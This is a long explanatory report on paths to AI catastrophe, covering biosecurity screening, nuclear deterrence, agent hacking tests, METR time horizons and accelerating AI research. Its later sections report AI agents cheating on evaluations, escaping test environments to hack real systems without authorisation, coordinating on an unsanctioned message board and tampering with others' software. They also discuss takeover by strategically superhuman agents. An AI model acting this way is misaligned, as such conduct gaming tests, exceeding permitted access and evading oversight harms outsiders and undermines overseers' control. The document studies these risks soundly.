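The repair has held up fairly well so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four updated screening programs a harder test. Two performed robustly without any changes. Of the remaining two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other raised too many false alarms, each of which a company has to investigate. Newer versions of both programs did better.

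But the authors expect this kind of screening to become less effective. If future tools can design working proteins that barely resemble anything in nature, software that looks for resemblance won't recognise them. The obvious replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does, but as of July 2026 nobody had a version ready for use. Better software also cannot help with unscreened orders, and Halstead noted in 2024 that some synthesis companies did not screen at all.

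### Target recognition and nuclear deterrence

A military program that finds tanks in aerial photographs may use much the same methods as one that finds cats in holiday pictures, but the military program fails the test because its domain is weapons. In an ordinary war, it could cause many deaths by speeding up attacks or mistaking civilians for soldiers. If it examines 10,000 objects a day and gets 1% wrong, it makes 100 mistakes a day, and tired staff may not catch them all. The number of deaths would still depend on how many weapons the army has and how it uses them. Target recognition alone is therefore unlikely to kill several million people, unless it helps to start or widen a much larger war.

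Nuclear weapons are different because they can already kill hundreds of millions of people, and a narrow system would only have to change someone's decision to use them. Deterrence depends on each side knowing that the other could strike back after being attacked, so countries hide some of their weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers. If AI could find all of these by combining data from satellites, sonar and other sensors, an enemy might hope to destroy them in a first strike. The country that owned them might then be tempted to fire them in a crisis before it lost them.

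Even a very accurate program would struggle to find all of a country's mobile launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 similar-looking vehicles, and a program recognises 99% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers. It will flag 99 launchers and 999 ordinary vehicles, so only about 9% of the vehicles it flags are launchers. If it detects each launcher independently, it has only a 37% chance of finding all 100, and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. Watching the same vehicles for weeks would reduce these errors, but decoys would add new ones. The attacker would also have to hit the launchers before they moved.

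Submarines are harder still to find. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, and while AI can pick out a faint signal from noise, it can't recover one that no sensor detected. But each submarine's chance of being found may not be independent of the others'. A new way of detecting one might expose the whole fleet, so a force that had been safe for decades could suddenly become vulnerable.

A government that only suspects its weapons are exposed might build more warheads, keep missiles ready to launch at short notice or let local commanders fire without orders from the capital. All of these make an accidental war more likely, even if the enemy's sensors turn out not to work. But better sensing could also make war less likely by showing a nervous government that no attack is under way.

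It is well established that nuclear deterrence depends on hidden weapons. The claim that AI will reveal enough of them at once is a guess, and governments keep the relevant evidence secret. It is also uncertain how leaders would respond, since no country has ever tried to disarm another's nuclear force. The scenario deserves attention because the possible losses are so large and because it does not require general AI, but there is no good basis for estimating its probability.

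### Does a catastrophe need general AI?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has written an essay on which risks would remain if AI systems were narrow and had no aims of their own. Ngo calls the essay very speculative. It mainly considers what would make global totalitarianism, war between great powers, or the misuse of AI more likely or more harmful, though it also covers a different kind of concern, the possible suffering of digital minds. On war, Ngo draws on the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe and mentions the vulnerability of hidden nuclear forces, but doesn't develop the argument.

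Ngo gives more space to totalitarianism. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and those people can refuse. Ngo argues that the more of this work AI does, the smaller the ruling group can be, with a single permanent world dictator as the extreme case. AI could also make most human labour worthless, much as engines did with horses' labour, removing one source of ordinary people's power. Under the definition used here, this would be a catastrophe if nearly everyone permanently lost control over the future. It is less clear that narrow systems could cause it. A camera network that recognises faces is narrow, but replacing most workers, soldiers and officials would take either a general system or a very large collection of narrow ones.

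Ngo thinks persuasion might suit a narrow system because plenty of data exists on what persuades people, human psychology changes slowly, and influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world. Ngo distinguishes mass propaganda from "mind-hacking", which aims a much more powerful system at particular people, such as politicians. Ngo expects governments to ban the most direct forms of mind-hacking quickly, and worries more that propaganda will help would-be dictators take power. But a persuasive conversation can turn to almost any subject, so the best persuader may well be a general model.

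Ngo is less worried about one AI system controlling essential services such as the power grid. A single fault could be disastrous, but Ngo expects ordinary precautions to deal with this danger because it is predictable. That seems a little too confident, given the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour. Automated trading made the fall worse, and nobody had planned for the programs to interact as they did. Still, a brief market crash is far less serious than mass deaths.

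*AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes a more urgent version of the case. It argues that debate about artificial general intelligence lets sceptics dismiss all catastrophic risk as remote. An expert who wants to make a biological weapon needs only a model that is very good at biology. The article predicts that, because AI progress has been uneven, the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

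The biological example is convincing, and the Global Risk Index supports it to the extent that it found dangerous capabilities in specialised tools. Some of the other examples are weaker. A dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, would be very unlikely to kill millions. Transformer also uses "narrow" for any AI below human-level generality, including GPT-4o, a chatbot that can discuss nearly anything. The models that took over AISI's simulated network were also general-purpose, as are the systems that are best at hacking, though hacking itself may be a narrow skill.

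Transformer itself accepts that loss of control depends on general AI. Ngo's essay makes a similar concession. It once included a scenario, based on the work of alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which people gradually lose control. Ngo removed it after Christiano said the scenario was not meant to be about narrow AI without aims of its own.

Some people go further and argue that human extinction, by any route, would require general AI, because killing everyone is much harder than killing very many people. Some people live on remote islands or work in isolated research stations, and once a pandemic began, others would close borders, wear protective equipment and develop treatments. A virus can mutate but cannot plan, and the tool that designed it does nothing unless somebody runs it again. Killing the survivors would take an opponent that understood their defences, found ways round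 them and kept going for years. That opponent would have to be a general agent, or a large and determined group of people who were somehow safe from their own weapon.

This argument is good for pathogens like those of the past but weaker for threats with no precedent. Chan and colleagues discuss mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things normally use. Nobody has made one, but scientists fear that immune systems might fail to detect them. If such an organism could spread through the environment, it might threaten humanity's survival without having to outwit anyone. The argument also doesn't cover smaller catastrophes. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive, and a biological AI tool could help cause one without any knowledge outside biology.

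## General agents: hacking, long tasks and strategic action

A language model produces text and then stops. To turn one into a general agent, a developer gives it a goal and uses agent software to run it in a loop. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next instruction. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or reaches its spending limit.

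The loop doesn't add to the model's knowledge of chemistry or computer science, but it can still raise the risk a great deal. A chatbot can only explain how to break into a network, so the person asking has to understand the explanation and do the work. An agent can do the work itself once the person states the goal. Righetti's estimates suggested that most human attackers would give up on a long project, whereas an agent continues for as long as somebody pays for the computation.

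Planning helps an agent get past obstacles, because it can look for another approach when one fails. If a step has three independent approaches, each with a 30% chance of working, at least one of them works about 66% of the time. In the formula for expected loss, tools increase the number of capable attackers, persistence increases the number of attempts, and planning increases the chance that an attempt succeeds. All three also matter for loss of control, because an agent may carry out a bad plan before anybody has read it, whereas people can ignore a bad plan from a chatbot.

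### Small errors and long tasks

In Aguirre's example of a 20-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 97% to 99.5% would increase an agent's chance of finishing from about 54% to about 90%. If any error ruins the task, as in that example, an agent that completes each step with reliability r has an even chance of finishing a task of ln 2 ÷ (−ln r) steps.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
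|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 23 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

If an agent's error rate falls to a sixth, it can manage tasks about six times as long. An agent can get the same benefit by noticing and fixing its mistakes. If it gets 3% of steps wrong but repairs five out of every six errors, only 0.5% of steps stay wrong, which puts it in the second row of the table. This improvement would barely change its score on a test of knowledge.

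### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, METR paid people to attempt each task, with bonuses for speed or success, and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded as the task's length. It then gave the same tasks to language models and estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time.

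A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long they take a person. The model itself may need more or less time. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours, and the horizon doubled about every seven months.

METR's tasks are now too short for the best models. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR introduced a new set in January 2026, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that few of these were difficult for the latest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a guide to the results, notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

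Cheating has made the measurements still less certain. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest is the most useful as a rough minimum, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

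A model can fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon, even if the horizon estimate is reliable. If errors came at a constant rate, the task length a model could complete 80% of the time would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and just over one hour for 80%, a ratio of nearly 14 to 1. This gap is much wider than a constant error rate would produce, most likely because some tasks are much harder for a model than their length suggests. METR's tasks test software and research skills, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could run a company or an election campaign.

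### Claude Mythos Preview

Testers can measure hacking better than any other dangerous ability. They can build a network nobody depends on, let an agent attack it and see whether the agent takes control. Nobody can safely run a similar test of whether an agent can create a pandemic virus.

AISI applies a version of METR's method to hacking tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months. At the newer rate, task length grows nearly sixfold a year, compared with less than threefold at the older one. But AISI later found that letting models use more computation changed both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

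AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

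OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, a developer could not avoid creating an agent that can hack just by leaving hacking out of its training.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Some people thought the company was exaggerating, and the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The review distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it, because an attacker needs to do both.

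There was strong evidence of a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the dispute arose because some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

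The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, and raised four false alarms.

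Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's main advantage was judging which ones were real and serious. This judgment matters because people have to check each reported flaw. A Cisco executive made a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Another person quoted there said that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than older models, which makes the work easier for attackers as well as defenders.

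Early users also thought that good results still depended on skilled people directing the models and checking their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). This was reasonable in May 2026 but soon became outdated.

### The hardest simulated network

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The simulated company did sensitive research and followed many of the usual security recommendations. The agents were told to take control of its research systems and received no further help.

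| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
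| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the differences between the models tested in spring may be partly luck. The December results are much clearer, because 12 successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 78%.

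*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both cost roughly $10 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper because it was faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive had expected the cyber range to remain unbeaten for a lot longer.

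Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists others. The network had automatic protection but no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

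The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these, since a 15-hour attack gives an alert team plenty of time to notice it. The router error means the test is better evidence about taking over a network from inside than about breaking in. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the favourable conditions can't explain the difference between it and the newer models.

Zero Energy was small, with no real employees and no forgotten old equipment. This may have made the task easier or harder, because real companies have far more to search through but also more mistakes to exploit. AISI thinks that better agent software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

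In a separate test in September 2026, the security company Irregular evaluated GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% in each of these groups. Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, "Elite". OpenAI nevertheless rates both GPT-6 models at its highest level of cyber risk, and AISI's results support that rating.

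### From tests to real attacks

Criminals were slower to benefit than these tests might suggest. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security updates at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin also cites a warning from Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, which is another example of slow adoption by institutions.

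By late November, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no ability that wasn't already available. So far, AI has mostly made hacking easier, and the evidence that it makes more advanced attacks possible comes from tests.

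To cause a catastrophe, a cyberattack would have to cut off something that keeps people alive, such as electricity or water across a large region, for longer than people could cope. Cooling Tower is the closest of AISI's ranges to this, because it simulates industrial equipment. Taking control of such equipment is only one step towards a catastrophe, because engineers can often run it by hand and other regions can send help. An attack on many regions at once would be harder to recover from, and cheap agents that work in parallel make such an attack easier to attempt.

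### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and, without authorisation, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). According to *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's review of that model, a METR investigation found that the agents had faced an impossible task. They looked for a way out and ended up working together on an unauthorised message board.

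Martin's September article reports that models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as using exposed passwords. During a routine test of its own, AISI also found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later analysed an attempt by Anthropic's Mythos 5 to tamper with software that other people rely on.

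The agents' developers had trained them to break into systems and given them a target, and an agent that pursues a target persistently may treat the limits of a test as another obstacle. So none of this shows that the agents wanted freedom. That is only partly reassuring, because an agent can harm outsiders without a hidden aim, and the persistence that led it out of the test also makes it good at long tasks.

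Developers can train some of this behaviour away. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the limits set for it. The noze review reports violation rates of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. But in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's own simulations. A perfect score on one test therefore doesn't establish that a model will stay within its limits elsewhere.

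The tests are also less secure than testers assumed. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment and asked what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research history.

### Strategically superhuman agents

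An agent that can take over a computer network may not be able to take over a country. Some people who study AI takeover argue that terms such as "artificial general intelligence" are too vague about which abilities would be decisive. They propose watching for strategically superhuman agents, which would be better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Such action requires the skills of outstanding chief executives, generals and political leaders.

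On this argument, AI agents will not threaten humanity's survival until they are at least about as good as people at strategy, but they probably will soon afterwards. Once an agent is better than people at strategy, people are safe only if its goals are compatible with theirs or they can accurately judge and limit what it can do. Otherwise they have lost control, even if nobody dies for years, because the agent will outmanoeuvre any later attempt to stop it.

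One objection is that strategy needs resources. A brilliant strategist running on a laptop with no money could not do much, and even the best human teams achieve little without funds, staff or authority. Defenders of the argument reply that "strategically superhuman" refers to what an agent can achieve in its actual situation, so the strategist on the laptop would not qualify. On this definition, an agent sealed inside a perfect simulation would have no strategic power, however clever it was.

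This reply answers the objection but makes the claim less informative. If the term covers only agents that already have enough skill and resources to beat the strongest human groups, the claim that people cannot beat them is nearly true by definition. The reply leaves open how an agent would get from the laptop to that position. Hacking is one plausible way, since it can provide money, computers and private information. The AISI results therefore weaken the objection about resources, although stolen computers don't provide military force and their owners can switch them off.

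Another objection is that humans will have AI help too. If generals and ministers use ever better AI advisers, the best human groups will improve, and an agent will need to be more capable to surpass them. In principle, people could stay ahead indefinitely. Defenders of the argument accept that this is possible but doubt that it will last, because an independent agent could use most of the same advisers and tools. The exceptions are improvements to human bodies and brains, which an AI system could not copy.

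The objection is stronger while people control the most capable systems, since an escaped agent would then face many others at least as capable. It fails if the advisers are unreliable, or if most of them are copies of the escaped model and share its flaws. Another possibility is to build agents that are uncertain about what people want and therefore ask permission and accept correction. This amounts to giving the agent compatible goals, and it would need to keep working as the agent became more capable.

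The proposal is a useful guide to what to measure, but it applies only to takeover by agents. People could also cause a catastrophe with a system that has no strategic skill, such as a biological tool. And an agent might become dangerous before it was better than people at every part of strategy. Chess programs beat grandmasters by searching faster and more deeply, while still judging positions less well. Similarly, an agent that can work continuously and run as thousands of copies might make up for weak political judgement.

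### Persuasion and planning over months

A strategic agent without a body would have to get people to act for it, so persuasion matters. The largest study of AI persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual helped much less.

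The most persuasive models changed people's minds mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is good evidence that a chatbot can shift political opinions and that a developer can make it better at this. But the study participants had little to lose by changing their minds. Persuading an official to hand over a password or an officer to disobey an order is a different task, and the official can check with colleagues first.

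There is less evidence on long-range planning. METR's longest tasks take a person a few working days at most, and the median successful attack on Zero Energy took less than two days. Those attacks do show real but limited planning. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes runs in which the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

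A bid for political or economic power would take months or years, against opponents who change their behaviour in response. The results of a decision might not be clear until long afterwards, and nobody could restart the attempt after a mistake. Hacking gives much faster feedback, because an agent usually finds out within seconds whether a command worked. Developers can also let agents practise on thousands of simulated networks, but they have no simulation of a government accurate enough to train on. Success at hacking is therefore weak evidence of skill at politics or war, though an agent doesn't need to be good at either to do serious damage.

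## AI systems that do AI research

Skill at AI research affects catastrophic risk indirectly. It does not by itself enable an AI system to infect anyone or cut off a city's water, but it changes how soon AI systems gain other abilities, including in hacking, biology and strategy. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, notes that some economic models predict that automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

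Suppose a dangerous ability would arrive in three years at the usual pace, and hospitals and governments need two years to prepare for it. If AI research goes twice as fast, the ability arrives after 18 months, half a year before the defences are ready. Better models would help defenders too, but faster AI research does much less to shorten the time institutions take to adopt those models.

Automated research could also contribute more directly to loss of control. If AI systems do research faster than people can check it, a flaw in one model's aims could pass to its successors before anyone notices. Because automated research can add to the risk from every route to catastrophe, it could matter more than any single dangerous skill.

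### The research loop and where it can stall

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write the code to test it, run an experiment, study the result and decide what to try next. AI agents can help with all of these steps. Programming is among the easiest to automate, because an agent can run its code and see at once whether it works. If an experiment reveals a training method that gets the same result with half the computation, a company can use it to train a better model, which can then do the next round of research faster.

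Choosing experiments is harder than running them. If agents propose 1,000 experiments and the company can afford 50, progress depends on picking the right 50. Researchers call this judgement "research taste", and agents get much slower feedback on it than on code.

Even researchers who choose experiments well need chips to run them. A company that suddenly had ten times as many researchers but no more computing power would mostly have more experiments waiting to run. Some methods may also show their value only in very large training runs, so small tests would miss them. And researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

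### The growth condition

Whether the loop speeds up on its own depends on whether software improves faster than problems get harder. Software efficiency is how much a fixed set of chips can achieve. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and doubling software efficiency doubles the speed of research.

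If r is 2, total research has to grow 1.41-fold for efficiency to double. Each doubling then takes 1.41 times as much new research as the one before, but the AI works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 71% as long as the previous one. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much new research as the one before, so it takes twice as long even though the AI works twice as fast.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for four successive doublings, in months |
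|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If r never fell, the top row would imply infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, but a great deal of progress could happen first.

Limited computing power raises the value of r needed for progress to accelerate. If researchers' labour and computation for experiments matter equally, doubling the labour alone makes research only 1.41 times as fast. With r at 2, each doubling would then take the same 12 months, and progress would accelerate only if r were higher. More chips would speed up research, and so would software that reduced the computation needed for experiments.

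Even a feedback loop that slows down can produce a burst of progress. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, points out in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that AI would advance much faster once AI research was fully automated, whether or not the pace then kept rising.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about the loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data, including results for unreleased models.

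METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the yearly gain as about 15 points before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

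The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the tests, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. METR suggests the drop may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the public evidence that AI was the reason.

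Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

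### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from better methods and more training computation. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments do not increase, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Because easy ideas also run out sooner, Cotra guesses that labour now has to speed up about tenfold.

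Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure in informal polls on the company's messaging system, saying they worked about 12 times as fast with the latest internal model. But METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing the small sample, the way the company framed the questions, and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

METR had seen that difficulty in its own 2025 randomised trial. Experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial had only 16 participants and used models that are now very old, so it doesn't show how large the speed-up is in late 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust polls. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a follow-up with about 40 developers.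 Such trials are getting harder to run because the people who gain most from AI may refuse to work without it, and leaving them out would make the measured benefit too small.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economics writer Karthik Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a labour speed-up of only about 1.3 times and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12 times. He thinks the true effect is a little larger. The survey probably misses some of the total benefit because its baseline was another capable model rather than no AI.

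By the same method, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than lose its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. This is a strong objection to the 12-fold figure, although it relies on a simple model of how labour and computing power combine.

Companies also report how much of the work AI does. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). It is hard to tell from this figure how much Claude speeds up the research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be lower because Claude takes time to do its share, or higher because it also helps with work that people lead.

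### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters estimated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have been. This is consistent with METR's numbers, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives a rate of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of an effect this large by November below 4%.

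All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They consider this an emergency because they don't think companies are on track to give such a researcher safe aims before it starts building its successors.

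The forecasters used several methods:

| Method | Forecast date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because all four depend on data from one company and two rely on METR's estimate. If experiments caused much of the acceleration, or staff overstated their gains, several of the dates would move later together. The authors published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted these would change the main conclusions.

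Past forecasts are also inconclusive, because they have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their group's AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

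### Rapid acceleration or lasting bottlenecks?

Cotra and the AI Futures Project expect the gains to compound, because each better model will speed up researchers further. This loop is also called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration. METR limited this finding to the next 12 months, and Anthropic removed the analysis of several bottlenecks.

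Tadepalli's main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in computation for training but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In one model, doubling the usual growth rate of that computation would by itself have made progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be surprising if better internal models gave a company a decisive and growing advantage. Public releases are imperfect evidence of this, because companies can keep their strongest models private.

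Davidson takes a position between the two. A doubling in the pace of progress without faster growth in training computation is evidence against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless, but it doesn't test the more plausible view that limited computation will stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. Davidson therefore thinks an ever-faster loop has become more likely but is far from inevitable. This seems the most reasonable reading, because a company can double its pace before it reaches such a limit.

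Better measurements could narrow the disagreement, and the most useful would be the amount of computation Anthropic has used for experiments each month since 2024. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it allocates computing power, AI's share of research, and how well people oversee its agents. The computing figures would help here only if they separated experiments from training and from serving customers.

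Anthropic could also ask its own researchers OpenAI's question about how much of their computation for experiments they would give up to keep the best model. Answers of about 90% would support Cotra's estimate, and answers near 30% would support Tadepalli's. A trial that randomly assigned some teams an older model for a few weeks would be more convincing but expensive, and the teams would have to avoid sharing ideas.

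Progress in 2027 will also help show whether the loop is compounding. If it is, the yearly gain on Anthropic's index should rise well above 29 points even if training computation grows at its usual rate. A fall back towards 15 would suggest that the boost was temporary, unless developers had deliberately slowed down. A steady 29 would be harder to interpret because, by Cotra's reasoning, new ideas get harder to find, so AI would have to keep giving researchers more help just to hold that pace.

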